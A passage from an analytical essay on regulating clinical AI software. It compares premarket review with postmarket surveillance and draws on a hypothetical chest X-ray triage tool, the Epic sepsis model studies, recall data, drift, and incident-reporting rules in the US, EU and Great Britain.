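Shavell concludes that activities with significant health hazards generally need direct regulation, and software that can delay or misdirect treatment seems to fit that description. He still sees a role for lawsuits. In his model, if companies face a real prospect of paying damages, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, because fear of being sued leads the riskier companies to exceed it.

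However, the analysis compares regulation with lawsuits, not premarket review with postmarket monitoring. A regulator that monitored products in use and penalized the makers of bad ones would also avoid relying on patients to sue. So any reason to act before sale has to come from what changes once a product is on the market.

### Evidence as a condition of sale

One such change is in the manufacturer's incentives. A good study is expensive and may show that the product doesn't work. If a company can sell the product without the study, it has little reason to take that risk. Competition doesn't necessarily help. Hospitals that can't tell good tools from bad ones won't pay more for good ones, so a careful company can't recover the cost of its testing.

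A regulator that controls entry to the market gives companies a reason to test their products before selling them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has developed this idea in a series of models of the FDA and similar agencies. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator can veto it. The company can run experiments that everyone can see before it submits the product, and the veto encourages it to do so because the results may be the only thing that persuades the regulator. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) examine whether approval also affects buyers' initial confidence in a product. If it does, approval regulation benefits honest manufacturers as well as patients.

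Companies published little evidence on high-risk devices under Europe's older, less demanding directives, which let them sell a device that was probably safe and performed as intended without necessarily proving that patients benefited. CORE-MD, a European research project on device evidence, examined high-risk devices sold under those rules. Its paper *Lack of published evidence for high risk medical devices in Europe* reports that no randomised trial of any of the devices had been published by the date the device went on sale. For 30% of them, the researchers found no published report from before or after that date. Manufacturers may have shown unpublished studies to notified bodies, but doctors choosing a device could not have read them.

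Doctors can also demand evidence for themselves. Research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, described by the cardiology news site TCTMD in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, suggests that new devices sold poorly in Europe until trial results came out. This weakens the claim that only a regulator can make sales depend on evidence. But the doctors were often waiting for trials that manufacturers ran to enter the American market. Without the FDA's requirements, European buyers' caution might not have produced those trials.

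Companies also seem slower to produce evidence once they are selling the product. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study of devices in the FDA's breakthrough programme, which speeds up access to devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The FDA had required 46 postmarket studies of 30 of these devices, and 41.3% of the studies were delayed. Companies may be making too little effort, but they can also find it harder to recruit patients who can get the device without joining a study.

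The incentive applies only to the evidence that the regulator requests. Clearance for an X-ray triage tool depends on accuracy, so manufacturers measure accuracy, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found very few studies that focused on patient outcomes. This pattern is consistent with companies responding to the conditions of entry. If they do, they will also produce a lot of poorly chosen evidence when a regulator requires it before market entry.

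### A flaw in every hospital at once

A software flaw can affect many hospitals and still be hard to notice at any one of them. Suppose 200 hospitals use the X-ray tool and each sees 50 patients with collapsed lungs a year. If the tool's sensitivity is five percentage points lower than the manufacturer claimed, it misses 500 more cases a year than expected. That is only two or three extra misses per hospital on average, which radiologists could easily attribute to chance. A premarket test on a few thousand X-rays might find the problem before the tool is used on any of these patients.

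False alarms can add up in the same way. Babic gives the example of phone apps that detect a high heart rate. One unnecessary visit to a specialist costs little, but millions would cost a lot, and the app's maker would not pay for them.

Devices containing software are recalled more often than devices in general. Stern found that, among products the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2020, manufacturers recalled 7.3% of those containing software within two years, compared with 4.4% of all devices. Nearly all the software recalls were in the middle of the FDA's three severity levels, which covers temporary or reversible harm and a slight chance of serious harm.

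By the time someone discovers a flaw, hospitals may depend on the product. Suppose a hospital cuts its overnight radiology staff because an X-ray tool now sorts the queue. If the tool turns out to be unreliable two years later, the hospital cannot safely switch it off until it has hired more radiologists. Withdrawing a product is also harder politically than refusing to approve it, because withdrawal disrupts every hospital using the product, and the regulator may face opposition from them as well as from the company.

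This argument is weaker for software, which is easier to repair than most physical devices. A manufacturer can send a corrected version to 200 hospitals in a day, whereas replacing a faulty hip implant means operating on each patient again. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and some flaws have no quick fix. If the tool performs badly on portable X-rays because the training set contained too few, the company must collect more images, retrain the model and test it again. Entrenchment therefore gives regulators most reason to check before sale for faults that would be slow to detect and repair, and much less reason to delay a product over a cosmetic bug.

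### One review instead of hundreds

Central review also saves work. Annalise-AI's main test took more than 6,500 readings by radiologists. If 200 hospitals repeated the test before buying the product, radiologists would do about 1.3 million readings. Most hospitals would instead run a much smaller, less reliable test, or none.

A regulator can also demand information that a customer cannot get. *Dangerous Times* (2018), a law review article about drugs, reports that FDA reviewers receive hundreds of thousands of pages of data with a typical application, and may rerun the company's analyses, question the company and examine the records of individual trial participants. The article argues that markets sometimes produce private certifiers but cannot produce adequate validators without major intervention, because validation takes expertise, money and access to all the trial data. A 510(k) file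 for an X-ray tool is far smaller than a drug application, so a hospital with good data scientists could do more of this work itself, but it would still need the manufacturer to hand over the data.

How much effort this saves depends on what the regulator publishes. The gaps in the FDA's summaries can leave a hospital to repeat part of the work, and European hospitals may have even less information. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) quotes a notified body that told researchers clinical data were commercially sensitive. Centralisation also magnifies mistakes, because many hospitals may rely on the regulator's decision when it wrongly clears a tool.

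### Devices that reached Europe first

If premarket review prevents harm, devices that enter the market through a less demanding system should cause more problems later. Until fairly recently, there was little data to test this. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review from 2012, found only one direct comparison of European and American recalls, a consulting firm's report that was funded by the industry group AdvaMed and not peer reviewed. The review also describes a British study in which researchers asked manufacturers for details of 192 recalled or withdrawn devices, including the clinical data behind their approval. Only four manufacturers supplied the information.

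Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) came closest to a natural experiment in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They searched public and commercial databases and found 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received a European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 77 had reached the American market first and 232 had reached Europe first, including 103 without US approval. The researchers then looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

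NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* reports that 62 of 232 Europe-first devices (27%) had at least one alert or recall, compared with 11 of 77 America-first devices (14%). After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the estimated rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (plausible range 1.4 to 6.2). For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high.

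That is a large difference, but manufacturers chose where to launch, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. A company with an immature design had good reason to start in Europe, where it needed less evidence. The sample also contains only devices that eventually got a CE mark. It therefore leaves out any device that launched in America and was abandoned over a serious problem before reaching Europe, which makes the America-first group look safer. Alerts and recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on someone finding a problem and acting on it. The study also did not measure how many patients benefited from getting a device early.

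The study covers physical devices under European rules that the EU has since tightened. It is also less informative about 510(k), the route most medical AI takes, than about America's stricter routes. Of the devices that reached both markets, 40% went through 510(k) in the United States, and TCTMD reports that the median gap between European and American authorisation for these was one month. For new devices that needed premarket approval, the gap was 36.3 months. The result reasonably supports the view that requiring clinical evidence before high-risk devices are sold keeps some bad ones away from patients, but it provides little basis for estimating how many faulty X-ray tools 510(k) review stops.

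### The price of premarket review

Premarket review can also hurt patients by keeping a good product from them. *Healthcare AI Regulation* (Coleman, 2024), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that delays to superior AI injure patients, as faulty AI does. The delays can be long for high-risk devices. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 devices with new CE marks and found that American authorisation came three to seven years after European authorisation. Only 7 of the 27 had FDA authorisation.

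American patients lost out only if the other 20 devices worked, and nobody can know that without good studies. The European sales figures also suggest that many patients would not have received a new device before the trial results came out. Still, some delays surely harm patients. Hwang, who wants more transparency and does not favor weak rules, told TCTMD that the FDA could be more efficient with devices that have rigorous early evidence of a substantial benefit.

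For most medical AI, the one-month gap for 510(k) devices is a better guide than the gap of several years. It probably understates the delay, because it measures only the time between two authorisations, and a company may have spent a year preparing for both. Stern describes FDA submissions as costly and says they take from several months to years.

Companies spend some of that time finding out what the regulator wants. Stern's earlier research linked regulatory uncertainty to disadvantages for the first company to bring a new type of device through the FDA, and to small firms commercialising fewer novel devices. Formal guidance sped up the approval of new high-risk devices. This suggests the FDA could shorten some delays by explaining its requirements sooner, without accepting weaker evidence.

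Review costs are harder on small firms because they have fewer sales to spread them over. Coleman warns that badly designed rules can protect established companies from competition. Even without favouritism, a regulator may also decide faster about a company it already knows because it has less to find out. Carpenter and Ting predict that when testing is short, regulators will wrongly approve more products from large firms and wrongly reject more from small ones, and that the reverse will happen when testing is long. Tests of X-ray software on existing images are usually short, so small firms probably have more reason than large ones to worry about wrongful rejection.

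The data on market entry do not show how many small firms give up, because companies that never applied are not in the data. In Stern's sample, private firms made about 61% of AI devices but 69% of devices overall, so AI is somewhat more concentrated in publicly listed companies. The cost of review could explain the difference, but so could the cost of data and engineers. More than half the AI applications came from addresses outside the United States, so many foreign companies do get through review.

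Review can also help a little-known company. Stern notes that some digital health firms seek FDA authorisation voluntarily, to gain credibility with doctors and insurers. Without an authorisation it trusted, a cautious hospital might buy only from manufacturers it had already heard of.

Another objection is that the regulator may examine a version of the software that the manufacturer soon replaces. Babic calls this the update problem. It is worst for a model that keeps learning from new patients, because some of its answers keep changing and each change could require another submission. The manufacturer can avoid these submissions by freezing the model, but patients then lose the improvements that make machine learning attractive.

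The first review is still useful after an update. A manufacturer that has measured the X-ray tool's sensitivity on a well-chosen set of images can run the next version on the same images and see whether sensitivity has fallen. Without a proper test of the first version, it would have nothing to compare the second with. But each later version may differ more from the one the regulator examined, and testing on the old images will not reveal problems with scanners or patients that were not represented in them.

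## What can only be learned once a product is in use?

Testing its X-ray tool on a bigger or more varied set of images before sale would fill some of the gaps in what a manufacturer knows. Other gaps would remain after any test the company could realistically run, because the harm is too rare or because its cause does not exist until hospitals start using the tool. These remaining gaps are the main reason to regulate downstream as well as upstream.

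### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the X-ray tool has a fault that attaches a flag to the wrong patient's X-ray when two images arrive at almost the same moment. If this happens with probability *p* for each patient, a test on *n* patients will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* the test could plausibly have missed, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a harm did not occur in *n* patients, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*.

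The test of SmartChest used 300 X-rays, so a fault that never appeared in it could still affect up to one patient in 100. For the 3,252 cases in Annalise Enterprise's main test, the limit is about one in 1,100. A company would need to test about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. With 3,252 cases, the chance is 28%.

Hospitals reach these numbers quickly. If 200 hospitals each take 5,000 chest X-rays a year, together they will pass 30,000 in eleven days, and a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 will occur about 100 times a year. But each hospital will see it only about once every two years, so somebody has to combine the hospitals' cases before anyone can see a pattern.

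*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research methods, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a finding of none. Tests on stored X-rays do poorly by this standard because no doctor treated anyone on the basis of the tool's output. They can show the tool's errors but not the injuries those errors might cause.

Harms that resemble ordinary complications are even harder to find. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 patients already suffer serious harm from a late diagnosis, and the tool raises the number to 11. No single case would look unusual. A study would need about 1.6 million patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even years of use might not reveal the problem.

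### The same tool in a different hospital

The share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the patients tested:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the X-ray tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, about 32% of the patients it flags have one (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095)). If 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, the share falls to about 8% (0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099)), or one in twelve, the same as at the clinic described earlier.

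A hospital that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before buying the tool, but the answer is right only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%, so 14.5% of flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, as the formula predicts.

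The results by age were less predictable. Of the flags raised, 13.7% were correct in patients over 69 and 22.9% in those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% and 0.7%). If accuracy had been the same in both groups, the share of correct flags would have been much higher in the older one. It was lower because older patients without sepsis set off the alarm far more often, with specificity at 67.8% compared with 99.2% in the younger group. A hospital with many elderly patients could not have worked this out from the overall figures.

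### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of that alarm is probably the best-known case of a clinical prediction tool performing worse in hospitals than its developer had reported. The developer, Epic Systems, released the sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's electronic medical record software serves 54% of American patients, according to a statement by its chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

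*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan's university hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis. The model caught just 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, although alerts are most useful when doctors have been slow to act.

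The researchers summarised the model's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but argues that its definition, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

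A later Michigan study found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a patient's score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the alarm partly reflects what the doctor already suspects.

This case is weaker evidence for downstream regulation than it first appears. The Michigan researchers used historical records, so Epic or an independent tester could have done a similar study before hospitals switched the model on. Apparently, no regulator required one. In May 2026, a rival company said its product was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. That implies Epic's model spread without clearance. The case mainly supports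 independent testing, which could have come before or after release.

Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, released in 2022, that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic began work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it.

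| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital still could not safely copy another's settings. The threshold that suited Emory would have missed many more cases at Michigan.

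Old versions can also stay in use for years after a replacement comes out. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version was released, 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the first.

The four-system study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received Epic's alerts got antibiotics sooner and left hospital earlier. Even a mediocre predictor may therefore help patients if staff respond well to it, and accuracy figures alone cannot show whether it does.

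### Drift

A tool that once worked well at a hospital can also come to perform differently there because of drift, a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or the software itself.

COVID-19 brought an extreme change in hospital patients, and no test before 2020 could have included people with the disease. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled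 routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

Equipment changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or turns on image-enhancing software. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), FDA staff describe a study of CT scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers rated AI-enhanced low-dose scans higher in quality than ordinary standard-dose scans, but found only 136 of 161 tumours on the enhanced scans, compared with 159 on the ordinary ones. The study changed the dose and the processing together, so it cannot show which caused the misses. The readers were people, but a detection tool could face the same problem if a hospital began feeding it images that look better but contain less information.

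Practice changes when clinicians test different patients or treat them differently. If a hospital starts X-raying everyone after a certain procedure, a smaller share of the X-rays will show a collapsed lung, and a smaller share of the tool's flags will be correct. A tool can also affect the data used to judge it. The four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could make a false alarm look correct. Sepsis rates in the study stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

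The software changes when the manufacturer updates it. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) warns that even expected changes may add up to an unexpected difference in performance. Suppose five updates each cost the X-ray tool one percentage point of sensitivity. Each loss would be hard to distinguish from chance in a test of ordinary size, but together they would reduce sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Freezing the model would prevent these losses, but patients, scanners and hospital routines would still change.

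Drift is not always quick. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, checked the second version of Epic's model weekly at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. But a short period without detected drift is weak evidence about the next few years, and Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, notes that a decline can go unnoticed for months. Detecting drift reliably requires statistical methods, which have their own difficulties.

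### What people do with the output

A tool's effect on patients also depends on how clinicians respond to it. After months in which almost every unflagged X-ray turned out to be normal, a radiologist might start reading unflagged images faster and miss more abnormalities. A test of the software alone cannot measure this over-reliance. A study with radiologists can measure some of it, but they know they are being watched, and the study may end before they form habits.

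Over-reliance on AI can get worse when its output looks convincing. Delfino and colleagues give the example of a brain scan to which researchers had added an artificial lesion. When the researchers simulated scanning eight times as fast as normal, the lesion vanished from both the conventional image and the AI-processed one. A radiologist would probably have distrusted the conventional image because it was obviously poor, but the AI-processed image looked good enough to use. This demonstration did not measure how often radiologists are fooled.

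Clinicians may also pay too little attention to a tool. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they evaluated Epic's second version once per hospitalisation, but 24 when they evaluated its repeated predictions over time, which is closer to what staff would experience. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. In the researchers' simulation, muting for eight hours reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful. The hospitals ran the model without showing anyone its alerts, so the study measured the burden of alerts staff would face but not how often they would ignore them.

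Some hospitals will also use a tool outside its intended purpose, perhaps by treating an unflagged X-ray as normal. Ren and colleagues looked at the problems reported for 43 recalled AI devices. Twelve had problems with use, including failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected, and 11 had software faults. Among all the devices in their study, manufacturers had recalled 39% of those with a reported use problem and 4% of the rest. Popular devices probably attract more reports of every kind, so misuse may explain only part of that difference.

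Even the intended use can be too broad to test fully. Many imaging devices are sold in the United States for general diagnostic purposes, and the FDA staff caution against assuming that a manufacturer has evaluated every clinical task those purposes cover. They add that premarket reviewers cannot anticipate every use or cause of failure.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give a rough picture of the faults found after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial.

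Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Each event paired one recall number with one device, so a single fault could produce several events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for 44. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, which the researchers put at about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

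The early timing suggests that some faults missed in review show up soon after a device enters use. However, many AI devices are recent, and one cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its third year. This makes early recalls look like a larger share of the total than they will eventually be. Ren and colleagues, who counted recalled devices rather than recall events, found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall, so more than half of those devices were recalled after their first year.

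Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether a product combined software with hardware, and Ren and colleagues found a much higher recall rate among products that did. Lee and colleagues' figure may therefore partly reflect hardware faults. Ren and colleagues' own estimates of the effect of clinical evidence were much less certain. In Lee and colleagues' study, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies, which made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but large companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff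 to handle recalls.

If the link with validation is real, the study supports upstream regulation too, because better testing would have caught some of these faults before sale. The study undercounts the faults that emerge in use, because it leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

### Are patients being used as test subjects?

The main objection to learning from use is that patients are harmed before anyone corrects the fault. People in a clinical trial normally give consent, and an ethics board reviews the plan. Patients whose X-rays go through a newly cleared tool usually have neither protection. Some metal-on-metal hip implants that reached American patients through 510(k) without clinical studies caused serious harm. Software is easier to repair than an implant, but fixes can still be slow. At the end of Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls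 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Some failures can be found only once a product is in use. To look for a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a company would have to expose 30,000 people in a trial, and they would be test subjects just as patients who use the product after its release are. A longer trial would delay a useful tool for everyone else and still could not include a future epidemic, next year's scanner or the habits that radiologists form after using the tool for two years.

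This reply covers only failures that depend on use, so it does not excuse a company for releasing a tool with poor accuracy that a study of existing records would have revealed, as happened with Epic's first model. A hospital can also learn a good deal about a new tool before it affects anyone's care. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's second version silently on 198,494 patient visits, storing its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. A silent test like this can reveal problems with local patients and equipment, but not over-reliance or ignored alerts, because clinicians don't see the output.

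Once a product is in use, the number of patients a fault harms depends on how quickly someone notices it and acts. A fault that harms 100 patients a year across 200 hospitals will harm about eight if the manufacturer fixes it within a month, and 200 if that takes two years. Harvey reports that during 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI to the period when it is in real-world use, and argues that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

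## How does postmarket surveillance work, and what does it miss?

Postmarket surveillance means collecting and reviewing information about a device in use, then acting on it where needed. It can include studies and regular reviews, but much of it starts only when somebody notices and reports a problem.

Suppose the X-ray tool fails to flag a large collapsed lung at two in the morning, so the image waits three hours behind flagged ones. By the time a radiologist opens it, the patient has a tension pneumothorax and needs emergency treatment, followed by a week in intensive care. The patient survives, and the radiologist suspects that the tool caused the delay.

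### Reporting the failure in the United States

An American hospital must file a report within ten working days of its staff learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. If the radiologist had caught the miss before it hurt anyone, reporting it would have been voluntary.

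The manufacturer then usually has 30 days to report to the FDA, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. It must also report a malfunction that injured nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. If the hospital and the manufacturer both use their full normal time, the FDA will hear about this patient roughly six weeks after the radiologist became suspicious.

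The manufacturer, not the FDA, does most of the investigating. It needs to know which version of the software was running, what score the tool gave the image, what threshold the hospital had set and whether the hospital's system displayed the flags properly. If the hospital doesn't keep these records, the manufacturer may be unable to find the cause.

The report goes into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In March 2026, the agency launched a single system for adverse events across all the products it regulates, and it planned to move device reports there by the end of May. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, but this doesn't help with events that nobody reports. The system also drops some of the codes that companies used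 to describe events, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note for manufacturers from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Suppose the manufacturer finds that a recent update made the tool unreliable on X-rays from portable machines. It would probably send hospitals a corrected version, which can count as a recall in the United States even though no hospital returns anything. The company must tell the FDA within ten working days if it made the correction to reduce a risk to health. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. If this company refused to start one, and the FDA found a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the agency could order it to stop distributing the tool and to warn users, and could then order a recall.

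The FDA can also order a study. It can make a post-approval study a condition of premarket approval, but hardly any AI devices go through premarket approval. Its broader power comes from Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets it order surveillance of certain Class II and Class III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and start the surveillance within 15 months. The X-ray tool might qualify, although its manufacturer could object that a radiologist reads every image anyway.

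### Reporting the failure in Europe and Great Britain

The EU requires more of manufacturers before anything goes wrong. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, set out the main duties for radiology software. Under Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer must run a surveillance system suited to the device's risk and type. The manufacturer writes a plan for this system before selling the device. The plan covers methods, data sources and triggers for action, according to Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. Notified bodies can check compliance through unannounced audits.

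The X-ray tool's manufacturer must also produce a safety update report at least once a year if the tool is in Class IIb, or every two years if it is in Class IIa. These reports include sales figures and an estimate of how many people the device is used on. The manufacturer must also carry out clinical follow-up by actively gathering data from routine clinical use to confirm that the device performs as claimed and to look for unknown risks. But the law lets the depth of this work vary with the device's purpose and risk. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* concludes that the performance of radiology AI has mostly not been assessed systematically after release. It adds that studies of Viz.ai's stroke tool in routine care came from academic and related work, not from regulatory requirements.

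Under EU device law, member states must encourage hospitals and clinicians to report incidents, and some states require it. Once the manufacturer learns of the missed lung, it has ten days to tell the national authority, because the patient's health deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway.

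The manufacturer investigates, and the authority assesses the findings. Until it has told the authority, the manufacturer must not alter the device in a way that could compromise a later investigation. For software, that presumably means keeping a working copy of the faulty version before replacing it. If the manufacturer corrects the fault, it sends users a field safety notice explaining the problem. If the manufacturer does too little, the authority can order a correction, restrict sales, withdraw the product from the supply chain or recall devices already in hospitals.

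Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, even if no single case would matter much. In principle, this suits software well because reporting depends on a pattern across many cases, but manufacturers can find a pattern only in the incidents they hear about.

EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, should eventually bring incident reports together. Four of its six parts became mandatory on May 28, 2026, but the part for incident reports did not, so manufacturers continued to report to national authorities. This makes European data hard to use. To find safety notices about AI devices, Ren and colleagues had to use a tool that collected them from the websites of regulators in 18 countries. They started with 909 matching notices, many of them duplicates or irrelevant, and ended with 179.

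Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. The new surveillance regulations require a plan for each device, regular reviews, and incident reports to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within the same limits of two, ten and 15 days. Clinicians and patients can voluntarily report problems through the agency's Yellow Card scheme, but they may not know what happens next. MHRA's *Summary minutes* of a December 2025 meeting of Britain's national commission on healthcare AI show that commissioners discussed how to give staff and hospitals better feedback on the incidents they report. They also discussed access to safety data and whether hospitals can monitor AI at all.

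| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital's duty under device law** | Report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | None across the EU, but some states add one | None; Yellow Card reports are voluntary |
| **Manufacturer's deadline** | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on severity | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on severity |
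| **Who receives the manufacturer's report** | FDA | National authority | MHRA |
| **Regular safety report for a moderate-risk device** | Not normally required after 510(k) clearance | Every one or two years | Every one or two years |
| **What the regulator can order** | Warnings, recall, a section 522 study | Correction, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Restriction, suspension, recall |

### Why incident reports suit software badly

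All three systems work best when a device visibly breaks, but the X-ray tool may instead be wrong more often than it should be. If a hospital sees 50 patients with collapsed lungs a year and uses a tool with 90% sensitivity, it should expect five misses. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it should expect ten. None of the ten would look like a malfunction, because the manufacturer said from the start that the tool would miss some cases.

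Babic and colleagues similarly argue that a report about one patient cannot show whether a device's probabilities are wrong. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high.

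Missed diagnoses can also go unnoticed for a long time. A patient with a small collapsed lung may go home and seek care again days later, perhaps at another hospital, where doctors would have no particular reason to ask what software the first hospital used. Even at the first hospital, a radiologist who finds a collapsed lung that the software didn't flag may see it as ordinary work. Clinicians who find a tool useless may just ignore it, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody has to report software for being unhelpful.

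The number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how often people use the device. Suppose one tool has 20 reports from 4 million X-rays and another has five from 100,000. The second has a quarter as many reports but ten times the rate (50 per million versus five). MAUDE does not include the number of uses. European safety update reports are better in this respect, but most are not public, so a hospital can't use them to compare two products.

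Some manufacturers may also report several events together. Ren and colleagues found that 552 of 903 AI devices (61%) were eligible for a US program that lets companies send grouped summaries of certain malfunctions instead of separate reports. This saves paperwork, but one report can stand for many events.

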